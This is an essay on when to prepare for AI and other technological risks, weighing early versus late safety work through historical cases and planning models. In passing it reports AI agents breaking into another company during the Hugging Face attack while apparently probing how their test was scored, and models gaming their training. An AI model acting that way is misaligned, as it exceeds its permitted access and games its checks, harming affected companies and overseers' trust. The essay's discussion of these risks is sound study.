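Hanson (2022) argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that safety work done years in advance mostly doesn't help. People have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it works, and nobody can study the details of a system that doesn't exist. Money invested now instead of spent on analysis will also pay for much more analysis later.

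Hanson expects AI to develop as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers selling similar systems that improve gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them to passengers, the taxi firm will notice and replace it. An AI that runs a firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals sometimes stop obeying too, and the usual safeguards against this mostly work. He suggests liability insurance for harm to bystanders.

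A simple formula shows when saving beats spending. Money saved for *T* years does this many times as much good as the same money spent on safety work today:

(1 + *r*)^*T* × *k* × *q*

Here *r* is the yearly return, *k* is how many times more useful a given amount of work will be when the money is spent, and *q* is the chance that there will still be time to do it. Suppose the return is 5%. If the money is invested for 20 years, with *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, the result is 6.4, so waiting is much better. If it is invested for only 3 years, with *k* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.6, the result is 0.83, so spending now is better. The figures are invented, but they show that Hanson's argument is much stronger for a distant hazard than for a near one.

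In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says the benefits of waiting have to be weighed against any unusually early chance to influence the outcome. He doubts that AI offers such a chance, because progress would have to come in much larger jumps than it has in other broad technologies. In 2022 he observed that the leading systems had similar abilities, were improving gradually, and did not seem "remotely inclined to mount a coup".

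The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly fits his account, since people discovered and stopped it. It fits less well with his view that one owner's loss of control is mainly that owner's problem, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company. An insurer could pay for a break-in, but not for a catastrophe that also destroyed the insurer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Hanson counts what people gain by knowing more later, but not how much harder and more expensive it becomes to act on that knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this trade-off in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Once engineers had designed refineries and car engines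 around leaded petrol, for instance, governments needed decades to get rid of it.

AI has followed this pattern. In 2015 a limit on training large models would have inconvenienced only a few research groups, but nobody knew that language models would dominate the field, so nobody could have written a sensible limit. By 2026 the harms were easier to see, but the leading companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year from the technology.

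Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. For safeguards, this means building the means of control before deciding exactly how to use them. For example, manufacturers could add security features to chips so that inspectors can later check what the chips are doing, even if no government has yet decided what to forbid. Little is lost if the features turn out to be unnecessary, but if they are needed and nobody has built them, data centres will have to replace their chips.

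### Reasons to start early

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued with readers who accepted that AI would eventually be dangerous but saw no point in working on the danger yet. They compared such work to Alan Turing trying to prevent hacking in 1945 by advising people to keep their punched cards in a locked box.

Alexander replied that early researchers didn't need to write code for a future machine. They could look for problems that would affect many kinds of AI, and he gave three examples:

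- An AI trained by rewards might seize control of the reward instead of doing its task.
- An AI that weighs outcomes by their probability might give in to an absurd threat, if the threatened harm were large enough.
- An AI might carry out the literal words of an instruction, such as ending all conflict by killing everyone.

He also thought that later researchers might be misled by the systems they studied. Animals' brains had worked by reward for hundreds of millions of years before people learned to make pure heroin, which exploits that design. Similarly, a method that keeps a weak AI well behaved might fail once the AI is clever enough to get around it. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it within months, leaving no time to experiment. Some problems also take a long time to solve. Philosophers had been discussing Pascal's wager, which is related to the absurd threat, for 345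 years without finding a general solution. Even so, Alexander was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible, and about as confident that people should start on it.

Eleven years later, his three examples have a mixed record. The problem with rewards is now central. Developers struggle with models that game their training, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how their test was scored. Absurd threats have played little part in the failures that companies reported in 2026. Today's models usually understand what people mean, because they learn from human writing, although they may still not obey. One clear success in three is a fair result for work done without any advanced AI to study, but describing the reward problem early has not solved it.

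Ord (2014), in an article for the Global Priorities Project, asked which kinds of work should be done early and which late. His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness: the further off a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Somebody who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that the danger came from something else, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done decades too soon could easily have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

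Other work is worth more when it comes early. It is better to correct a wrong direction before people have gone far in it, and to acquire skills while there is still time to use them. Early recruitment can grow exponentially, and Ord thought one hour of it might bring in a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in stages, one after another, so hiring eight times as many people will not finish a project with eight year-long stages in one year. Ord was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

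He concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on setting direction, improving their own abilities and building the field, and leave most specific research until later. He made an exception for research that would show whether a risk was real or would win the field academic respect. One reader thought the exception should be wider, because good research attracts good researchers and teaches them things that planning can't.

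Events since 2014 suggest that Ord's schedule would have started most specific safety research too late. He relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, there were only about 13 years to prepare, and anyone who followed his schedule would have begun most of the specific research around 2024. Learning from human feedback, which became the standard alignment method, dates from 2017, when such work was mostly premature by his schedule.

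Building the field has also had a downside. Ord warned that a movement that grows fast may change its values. Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose speed now causes much of the alarm, were among the people drawn in by concern about AI safety.

### Designing safeguards ahead of time

Drexler's design-ahead is a more ambitious form of early work. If people finished designing a defence before the tools needed to build it arrived, design time would no longer delay the defence.

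Designing a safeguard years in advance requires a reliable description of the technology it will protect against. Chip designers know roughly what the next factory will be able to make, and Drexler believed that the laws of physics would let engineers work out what an assembler could do. But nobody can yet calculate how an AI model will apply its training in new situations, so engineers can't finish designing a safeguard for a model that doesn't exist.

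Even people who describe the technology correctly may not foresee what others will build with it. The Foresight Institute's guidelines were mostly about machines that copy themselves, but by 2006 Drexler preferred desktop factories. A ban on free-living replicators would not stop somebody from making weapons in such a factory.

The best example of design-ahead comes from cryptography. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed exactly how a large quantum computer could break the public-key encryption then in use, so cryptographers could prepare for a machine that nobody knew how to build. In 2005 Oded Regev published a mathematical problem that seems to be hard for quantum computers too. The main standard that the United States adopted in 2024 for exchanging secret keys is based on a version of that problem. No quantum computer can yet break ordinary encryption at full strength, so this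 work was done in advance.

Some of the cryptographers' other designs failed. In July 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a serious candidate for standardisation, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. This did little harm because nobody depended on SIKE yet. Cryptographers can learn which early work is sound by attacking one another's designs years before they face a real attacker. Alignment researchers can partly do the same by deliberately training misaligned models, but they can't be sure that a future AI will fail in the same ways.

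### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Soon afterwards Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and in 1934 he patented it in secret, eleven years before the first nuclear weapon.

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, investigated whether Szilard's foresight had made the world any safer. She did the work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions, which nobody had separately checked. Szilard had correctly predicted that physicists could achieve a chain reaction and use it to make bombs thousands of times as powerful as existing ones. He also foresaw that these bombs might matter in the conflict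 with Germany.

Szilard's patent achieved nothing. It is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it, but he did neither. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace pointed out to the historian that patents usually make an invention more public.

Szilard had more success after German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. He persuaded a number of physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. MIRI reports that the paper's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have made no difference because the project fell so far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt set up a committee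 in response, but it does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

The history gives Hanson some support. The step Szilard took eleven years ahead was useless, and the secrecy that may have helped came only six years ahead, when there were specific results to hide. But by then Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, which probably helped him see at once why fission was dangerous. His early work may have helped more by preparing him than through anything it achieved at the time.

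### The Asilomar conference

People often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference in California as a model of scientific foresight. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, to DNA from a virus that can cause cancer. They planned to put the result into living bacteria, but Berg gave up the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. The next year a new technique made it easy to combine DNA from any two organisms.

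In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments, and everyone observed it. The following February, the conference replaced the moratorium with guidelines that matched the precautions to the risk and ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much American medical research, made the guidelines a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

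Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the scientists were dealing with experiments they could already do, rather than acting years ahead. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they had spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, which might have been more lasting worries. Asilomar was therefore a successful quick response to a hazard that was already in view.

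The danger turned out to be close to non-existent, but even a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. It is less clear that these precautions would have worked against a real threat. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules would halve the problem if the organisms caused stomach aches, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay that by only about a month. Biologists also developed weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory, but these proved hardier than expected.

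The conference's most useful result was better laboratory safety, which didn't depend on the predicted danger. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count this among the most important results. Scientists from other fields had been rushing into the work without knowing how to handle microbes, and their methods shocked experienced colleagues. The new rules made them learn how. The guidelines were also easy to change, and scientists relaxed them as they learned that the risks were small. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's legacy in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in its specific rules.

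### The search for better examples

Neither Szilard nor the scientists at Asilomar faced quite the problem that AI safety researchers faced in 2015. Grace had asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell which features made that work look unpromising, and drew up a list from his answers:

- the danger is new
- few respected scientists are worried about it
- the prediction is complicated
- the remedy is useful only against this danger
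- there is little feedback on whether the work is helping
- the work begins at least fifteen years before the danger.

Asilomar had several of these features, but many eminent scientists were worried and the danger seemed immediate. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* uses the same list to look for other cases, because people had suggested that very few successful efforts had these features. In 2020 AI Impacts reported that a preliminary search of 10 to 20 hours had found no clear examples, but six cases that might qualify on closer examination.

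This is only a weak reason to have modest expectations of very early work, because the search was short and a danger that somebody quietly prevented leaves few records. The list also excludes many of the best cases. Cryptographers started more than fifteen years ahead, but they had a precise prediction and plenty of feedback.

AI safety no longer fits the list very well either. Many prominent researchers are now worried, laboratories can test safeguards on real models every day, and the danger may be only a year or two away. The poor record of safety work done without feedback from tests is weak evidence about such research. It is more relevant to molecular manufacturing, where nobody has a machine to test.

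### Waiting for a clear warning

People who prefer to wait usually expect a warning. According to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of the 2019 interview, Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late and doubts that people must coordinate anything big in advance. Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a warning everyone accepts will wait until the end.

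Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. People don't want to look frightened, so they try to appear calm while they watch the others, who are doing the same. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm's main job is to make it socially acceptable to leave, since smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is.

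He argues that no event short of AGI itself could do this for AI. People can always say that an impressive result came from a task that was easier than it looked, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion. Experts are also slow to see what is coming, because they judge by how hard the work feels with their present tools. The first three rows of this table are his historical examples, and the last two are from earlier forecasts of AI and molecular manufacturing.

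| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, 1901 | Powered flight is fifty years away | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Ernest Rutherford, 1933 | Useful energy from atoms is "moonshine" | The first nuclear reactor ran in 1942 |
| Enrico Fermi, 1939 | A chain reaction in uranium is 90% likely to be impossible | He built that reactor |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any human work within twenty years | They could not by 1985 |
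| Mike Treder, 2005 | Molecular manufacturing is almost certain by 2020 | It does not exist in 2026 |

The last two rows show that experts can also expect a technology far too soon, so an expert's doubt is not a sign that it is near. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only that expert opinion may give no warning, and his three cases are good evidence for that. Fermi's forecast also shows that people don't need certainty to act. According to Szilard, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10%, and the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it.

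One of Yudkowsky's readers compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is twenty more rolls. Suppose each roll takes a year and a safeguard takes six years to prepare. Someone who starts now has a 26% chance of being too late (1 − 0.95⁶), and someone who plans to start in three years has a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹). If AGI doesn't arrive in those three years, the expected wait will still be twenty years, so a planner who saw no reason to start earlier will have no new reason to start.

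AI progress is more predictable than a die roll because researchers can measure it, and in 2026 they got some warning from those measurements. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Within a week, the AI Futures Project called for a pause or slowdown, Tadepalli argued against expecting superintelligence in 2027, and Marcus thought the panic was misplaced. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of disagreement.

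In 2017 he wrongly expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against worries about AI until the very end. OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its board members, Christiano, are among those who have raised the alarm. Many insiders are alarmed, but they have not agreed on what to do.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers suggested in 2017 that a catastrophic accident, an "AI Chernobyl", might serve as the alarm. The Hugging Face attack was a real accident with a victim, but it was far too small to settle the argument, and a larger accident might settle it too late.

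A reader made a more promising suggestion. People respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, the reader observed, so they could also agree on a signal in advance and rehearse their response to it. AI companies have tried something like this by setting thresholds in their safety policies. OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities when the model reached the company's Critical level. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress has worked less well, because outsiders can't see the evidence they would need to tell whether the company has met it. An agreed signal works best when someone independent can measure it and the response has already been decided.

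Yudkowsky doubts that any signal would help much, because institutions that have ignored a danger for years will not suddenly become competent when the signs become clearer. Asilomar is a counterexample, since molecular biologists had careless safety habits but still stopped the potentially dangerous experiments about a year after recombinant DNA techniques appeared. The letter asking them to stop was an effective signal because so many leading scientists had signed it that concern became respectable. AI companies would find it harder to follow this example because they have far more money at stake than university laboratories did.

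Whether it is safe to wait for a warning depends mostly on how long the response takes. Fission was discovered about six and a half years before the first atomic bomb. That was long enough to organise voluntary secrecy, which failed, but far too short for the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which came into force in 1970. A software company that can restrict a model in a day can safely wait for a warning, but a government that needs a treaty or new chips has to start before one arrives.

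### Early work that keeps its value

When people don't know what form a danger will take, they can choose work that helps in many cases. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, recommends measures that are useful, or at least harmless, from many points of view. Better laboratory safety after Asilomar was one such measure. Good computer security at AI companies is another, since it protects models from thieves even if no AI ever tries to escape. Trained people, trusted organisations, and rules that regulators can easily tighten or relax are also adaptable.

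Specific work is more valuable than general work if its assumptions turn out to be right. Suppose a safeguard for one kind of AI would halve the risk if the dangerous systems are of that kind and do nothing otherwise, while a general measure would reduce the risk by 20% in every case. If there is a 30% chance that the dangerous systems will be of that kind, the specific safeguard reduces the risk by 15% on average, so the general measure is better. The two are equal when the chance is 40%. At 90%, the specific safeguard reduces the risk by 45%, more than twice the reduction from the general measure.

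In 2015 nobody could have been 40% sure what dangerous AI would look like. If it arrives in the next few years, it will very probably resemble the language-model agents that companies already run, so specific work on monitoring, testing and aligning those agents is now likely to be worth doing. Later systems may be different, especially if AI designs them. The design of molecular manufacturing machines is still so uncertain that developing detailed safeguards for them is a poor use of effort. It is more useful to build expertise in the field, monitor progress carefully, and develop basic theory that would apply to many designs.

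## Which arrival date should preparation be planned for?

Nobody knows when a dangerous technology will arrive, but anyone preparing for it has to choose a date to work towards. According to the Foresight Institute, Drexler advised people in 1994 to plan on nanotechnology arriving in 20 years if they were thinking of the benefits, and in 10 if they were worried that a competitor would get it first. He called both figures conservative.

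An early arrival date and a late one can both be conservative, because the cautious choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. A manufacturer that puts off replacing its machines because nanofactories are coming will suffer if they come late, so it should assume a late date. An army with the same forecast should assume an early date, because it will suffer if a rival gets nanofactories before the army has built its defences.

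Both dates, 2004 and 2014, passed without any nanofactories. Anyone who had prepared for a competitor by 2004 would have spent the money too soon, though some of the work might still be useful. Anyone relying on the benefits by 2014 would still not have them, and since the technology may be impossible, the most cautious plan was not to count on them at all.

### Choosing a date by the cost of being wrong

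A simple rule connects the date to the two costs. Suppose that each year by which the technology arrives before the planned date costs *a*, and each year by which it arrives after that date costs *b*. Moving the planned date a year later adds *a* to the cost if the technology is already there, and saves *b* if it isn't. These balance when the probability of arrival by the planned date is

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

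In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander gives a forecast for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His single forecast leads to three planning dates:

| Cost of the two mistakes | Probability to plan for | Planned date |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival costs three times as much | 25% | 2027 |
| Both cost the same | 50% | 2034 |
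| Late arrival costs three times as much | 75% | 2045 |

Somebody who fears AI and somebody relying on it to pay for a pension could therefore plan for dates 18 years apart, even if they agree on how likely each date is. The median is the right date to plan for only when guessing too early and guessing too late are equally harmful.

Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, wants everyone to treat the date with a 10% chance of AGI as the deadline for preventing a catastrophe. In January he thought that date fell in 2026. By the rule above, the 10% date is the right choice if being a year late does nine times as much harm as preparing a year too soon, but for human extinction the ratio should be far higher.

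The rule also treats every year of lateness as equally bad, but a defence against extinction that comes a month late is as useless as one that comes ten years late. For such a defence, finishing a year sooner is worthwhile whenever the chance that the hazard arrives in that year, multiplied by the loss the safeguard would prevent, exceeds the downsides of hurrying. If the loss is enormous, that is nearly always true, and the best date is the earliest possible one. Even that may be too late. Colbourn's safeguard was a global treaty banning superintelligence, and governments that began negotiating in January 2026 could hardly have finished within the year. Hurrying also takes people and money that other safeguards need, so planners have to decide how much effort each possible date deserves.

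### Why an unlikely early arrival can deserve extra work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that extra work on an early arrival may be worth more than its probability suggests, because fewer people will have had time to work on it. Dividing effort by probability alone could therefore give too little to early dates. Researchers who are still at school today will have decades to help if AI comes late, but only people who are already working can help if it comes early.

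His model assumes that nobody knows whether the problem needs 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 person-years of work. Doubling the work from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years then improves the chance of success by about as much as doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000, although the second doubling takes ten times as much work. The value of an extra person-year is therefore roughly proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work that people will do before they need the solution.

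Suppose researchers will do 5,000 person-years of work before an early arrival and 50,000 before a late one, and that work on one case doesn't help with the other. If the probability of early arrival is *p*, an extra person-year is worth the same in both cases when

*p* / 5,000 = (1 − *p*) / 50,000,

which gives *p* = 1/11. So the early case deserves as much extra effort as the late one even if it has only a 9% chance of happening. If its chance is 20%, an extra person-year spent on it is worth 2.5 times as much as one spent on the late case.

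Still, it would be a mistake for everyone to switch to the early case, because each additional person-year spent on it adds less value as the total grows. In this model, the work on each case should be proportional to that case's probability. If early arrival has a 20% chance and the late case gets 50,000 person-years, the early case should get 12,500, which is 7,500 more than it was due to receive.

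Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. He counted AI as arriving "soon" if it came within 20 years and "later" if it came in the 50 years after that.

| Ratio | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of soon, compared with later | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work for soon, compared with later | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
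| Total work by the time of arrival for later, compared with soon | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far for later, compared with soon | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The second ratio accounts for people seeing near problems more clearly than distant ones. Multiplying the first three medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on an early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on a late one. But the three lowest estimates make work on the late case about eight times as valuable, and the three highest make work on the early case about 150 times as valuable.

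Cotton-Barratt also considered the possibility that work attracts more work. If each field grows exponentially and somebody increases all the work ever done in it by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. The contribution grows with the field, so a late arrival no longer makes it less valuable. Its value depends instead on how much work people have already done, and the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Counting only this effect, work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. He thought the right answer was somewhere between the two models, and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early arrival.

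Later forecasts support his advice. In 2015 most of his colleagues thought AI was much less likely to arrive before 2035 than after, but the November 2026 forecasts put its arrival well before 2035.

### When extra work on the early case is wasted

The 1/*x* rule assumes that every additional person-year gives some chance of success, which is false when the work cannot finish in time. In the example above, suppose we know that the problem needs at least 20,000 person-years. Adding 1,000 to the 5,000 available before an early arrival then achieves nothing, even if early arrival is nearly certain. The same 1,000 could still help if arrival is late, because the total has already passed the minimum.

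Calendar time sets a similar limit. If an inspection system takes six years to set up and AI will take over research in one year, hiring another hundred inspectors will not get the system ready in time.

Cotton-Barratt suggests that people preparing for an early arrival could assume a particular kind of AI and try to solve the problem for that kind only. This smaller safeguard might be ready in time, while a general solution would not be. If AI comes later and looks different, much of the work will be useless.

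The argument also depends on preparation for an early arrival being neglected, and some people think it no longer is. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi says that people working to reduce existential risk strongly overemphasise plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and argues that such an early arrival isn't extremely likely. Even if he is right about the probability, today's division of labour may be reasonable, because work for an arrival in 2027 has to happen now, while most of the work for 2045 can happen in the 2030s. The total work done before each arrival needs to be balanced, including work that people will do later.

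### What success is worth at each date

Cotton-Barratt compared the chances of averting a catastrophe and assumed that success would be equally valuable whenever it came. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, drops that assumption. It compares three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, Taylor and MacAskill ask how much good a given effort would do if that date proved correct, and they call this the date's leverage. A planner deciding what to work on would multiply each date's leverage by its probability.

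Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if people go on to use their freedom well. Taylor and MacAskill therefore estimated the chance that the world would avoid other disasters after escaping a takeover. These include a tiny group seizing power, a major war or pandemic, and people committing themselves permanently to bad values. Each multiplied their own guesses to get a score for the value of the future:

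| Automated AI research by the end of | Taylor's score | MacAskill's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both gave 2035 the highest score. They thought a sudden transition in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, and that by 2045 authoritarian governments, especially China's, would be more likely to lead. On these scores, success in 2035 is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as success in 2027. If an effort would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in 2035, it is therefore better to direct it at 2027 only if it would reduce the risk in that year by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points.

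Forethought thinks that researchers and policy experts who already know the field can probably pass this test, because few others could help in time. Donors probably can't, because starting organisations and training researchers takes time, which makes it hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before 2028. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and many of the people in AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If that continues, its resources will be about two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Donors may also be able to hire AI researchers by then. For people who want to improve the world that follows rather than prevent a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends planning for dates such as 2045, when it expects humanity to have a better chance of surviving.

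Taylor and MacAskill admit that on a different day they might have given the highest score to the earliest date. More usefully, they point out that the right date depends on what a person has to offer. A security engineer at an AI company shouldn't necessarily plan for the same year as a foundation with a large endowment. METR's November assessment made 2027 look more likely, so both have reason to give that year more attention, but the foundation still has the problem of finding something useful to fund.

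### Plans for the next year or two

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, asked what anyone would do if AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company by 2027. He thought this was plausible and was concerned that so few detailed plans for it were public.

His own outline depended mainly on technical tools, including using AI to automate research and AI control, which means preventing AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. In a comment on *What's the short timeline plan?*, a reader pointed out that this was a plan for a world in which governments stayed out. If the technical tools proved inadequate, the reader wrote, the plan would have to rely on the US government to oversee development, restrain the race between companies and greatly improve their security.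 Engineers can work on control inside a company without waiting for Congress, but they cannot stop a rival company from skipping the same precautions.

By November 2026 there was much less time left. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He expects that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI research is accelerating, avoiding a catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He thinks most people in non-technical AI safety jobs are doing work that won't pay off by then, and that they should switch to one of three campaigns:

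- persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments
- getting California to pass a law or issue an executive order
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurs within six months.

Jurkovic recommends that technical people outside the companies do work that would make a pause practical, such as measuring AI progress, the automation of research and how companies use their computing power. He also wants outsiders to investigate incidents and signs of misalignment from inside the companies, whose staff would give them time and access. Some people would continue to work on alignment and control, especially of the first automated researchers.

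The measuring work is feasible on a short deadline, since METR assessed Anthropic in only 11 weeks. Passing a law would be harder, since California's recent AI law took nearly two years, including a failed first attempt. An emergency law or an executive order could be quicker, but California would have to act about twice as fast as it did then to meet Jurkovic's deadline. Companies can act within days when they want to, so the first campaign has the best chance of meeting the deadline, provided they agree.

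Jurkovic's forecasts show the danger of tying a plan to one date. In December 2024, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, he expected AGI in about three years. In February 2026 he added a note to it that moved his median to the end of 2029, because he had somewhat overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. On 17 November he changed his median to the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment. Someone who followed each revision might have started a three-year project in spring and abandoned it in autumn.

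### Plans that allow for more than one date

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it would fail should superintelligence arrive by 2027, or if it is built around the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they happen later. He has seen no plan that would probably make superintelligence go well if it arrived in 2027.

Few single projects could pass his test, as some examples show:

| Work started at the end of 2026 | If AI takes over research at the end of 2027 | If that happens in 2035 |
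|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement of AI progress | Some results in time | Useful, if repeated |
| Monitoring and control of present AI agents | Partly ready | Useful experience, but the methods may need replacing |
| A campaign for an immediate pause | Could succeed in time | May have cost its supporters credibility |
| Support for candidates for junior political office | Too late | Some may have reached senior office |
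| Recruiting school and university students | Too late | Many will be experienced researchers |
| An inspection treaty that needs new methods | Too late | Probably late, on the record of START |

However, different projects can prepare for different arrival dates. Cotton-Barratt preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single strategy meant to handle both early and late arrival. In an invented example, AI has a 40% chance of coming early and a 60% chance of coming late. A plan aimed at early arrival has a 30% chance of preventing a catastrophe if AI comes early and a 5% chance if it comes late, which gives it a 15% chance overall. A plan that works only for late arrival, and has a 30% chance of success in that case, has an 18% chance overall. If dividing the effort between the two gives a 20% chance in either case, the overall chance is also 20%. Dividing the effort works best here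 because the first part of each effort adds the most to the chance of success.

Mowshowitz's demand is therefore more reasonable for a government or the AI safety field as a whole than for each person in the field. One researcher can prepare only for 2027 if others are preparing for 2035. These researchers may also be preparing for different dangers. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a climate change example. If warming does enormous damage within ten years, the cause will probably be unforeseen feedback effects, whereas damage later in the century could come from the steady accumulation of emissions. The dangers from AI in 2027 and in 2045 may differ as much.

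A plan for several dates also needs a way to tell when to change course. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as the point at which AI has automated half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance in AI may be small enough for people to ignore. People might not agree on whether a vaguer trigger had been met. A commenter on the essay *Broad timelines* suspects that they would argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over from humanity, as they have about AGI.

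### Problems that could wait for AI to help

If AI arrives early, some preparation might be unnecessary because the AI could do the work. Many people who expect superintelligence think this is true of every problem except alignment. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems better than people could.

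MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a laboratory gains little by spending more on searching for drugs by hand, because AI will soon overtake anything the laboratory finds. They see similarly limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now, since they expect it to come late in a period of very rapid progress. They still want a few people to become experts, because nanotechnology could affect other problems.

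Whether preparation for molecular manufacturing can wait for AI depends on how soon nanofactories would follow and how much of the work AI could speed up. Suppose AI takes over research in 2030, nanofactories arrive five years later, and a safeguard would take people ten years to prepare. If eight of those years are design and two are negotiation, and AI makes design 20 times faster, the work takes 2.4 years and can safely wait until 2030. If two are design and eight are negotiation, the work takes 8.1 years, and starting in 2030 would finish it about three years too late. Phoenix's international administration for nanotechnology would have taken mostly negotiation. It therefore makes sense to leave the design of defences to AI, but there is less reason to delay the diplomacy until then.

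MacAskill and Moorhouse name several problems that cannot wait:

- **Dangers that come before the help.** A group of people could use AI of middling ability to seize a country or a company. More capable AI could not reverse this later, because that group would control it. Destructive technologies could also arrive before AI can defend against them, as could AI that manipulates public debate.
- **Rules that are hard to change later.** Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and may make new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last major space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
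- **Work with built-in delays.** Treaties, political appointments and the education of leaders take years, and AI may not speed them up much. Whoever holds office when superintelligence arrives will decide how to use it.
- **Bargains that depend on not knowing who will win.** The United States and China might now agree that the winner of the AI race will share its benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. For each, a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world could be better than a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make the offer.

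Some early work also lets people get help from AI sooner. Scientists can collect the data that a specialised AI system would learn from and define the questions it should answer. Governments can train their staff and change the rules that keep officials in sensitive jobs from using the best models. During very rapid progress, getting this help even a few months earlier could mean having it before the problem arrives.

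Unfinished research may be useful in the same way. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* (2025) argues that people can give an incomplete research programme to a capable AI and ask it to continue. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. A mathematician with a 30-year approach to alignment would then have a reason to carry on even if AI were only two years away.

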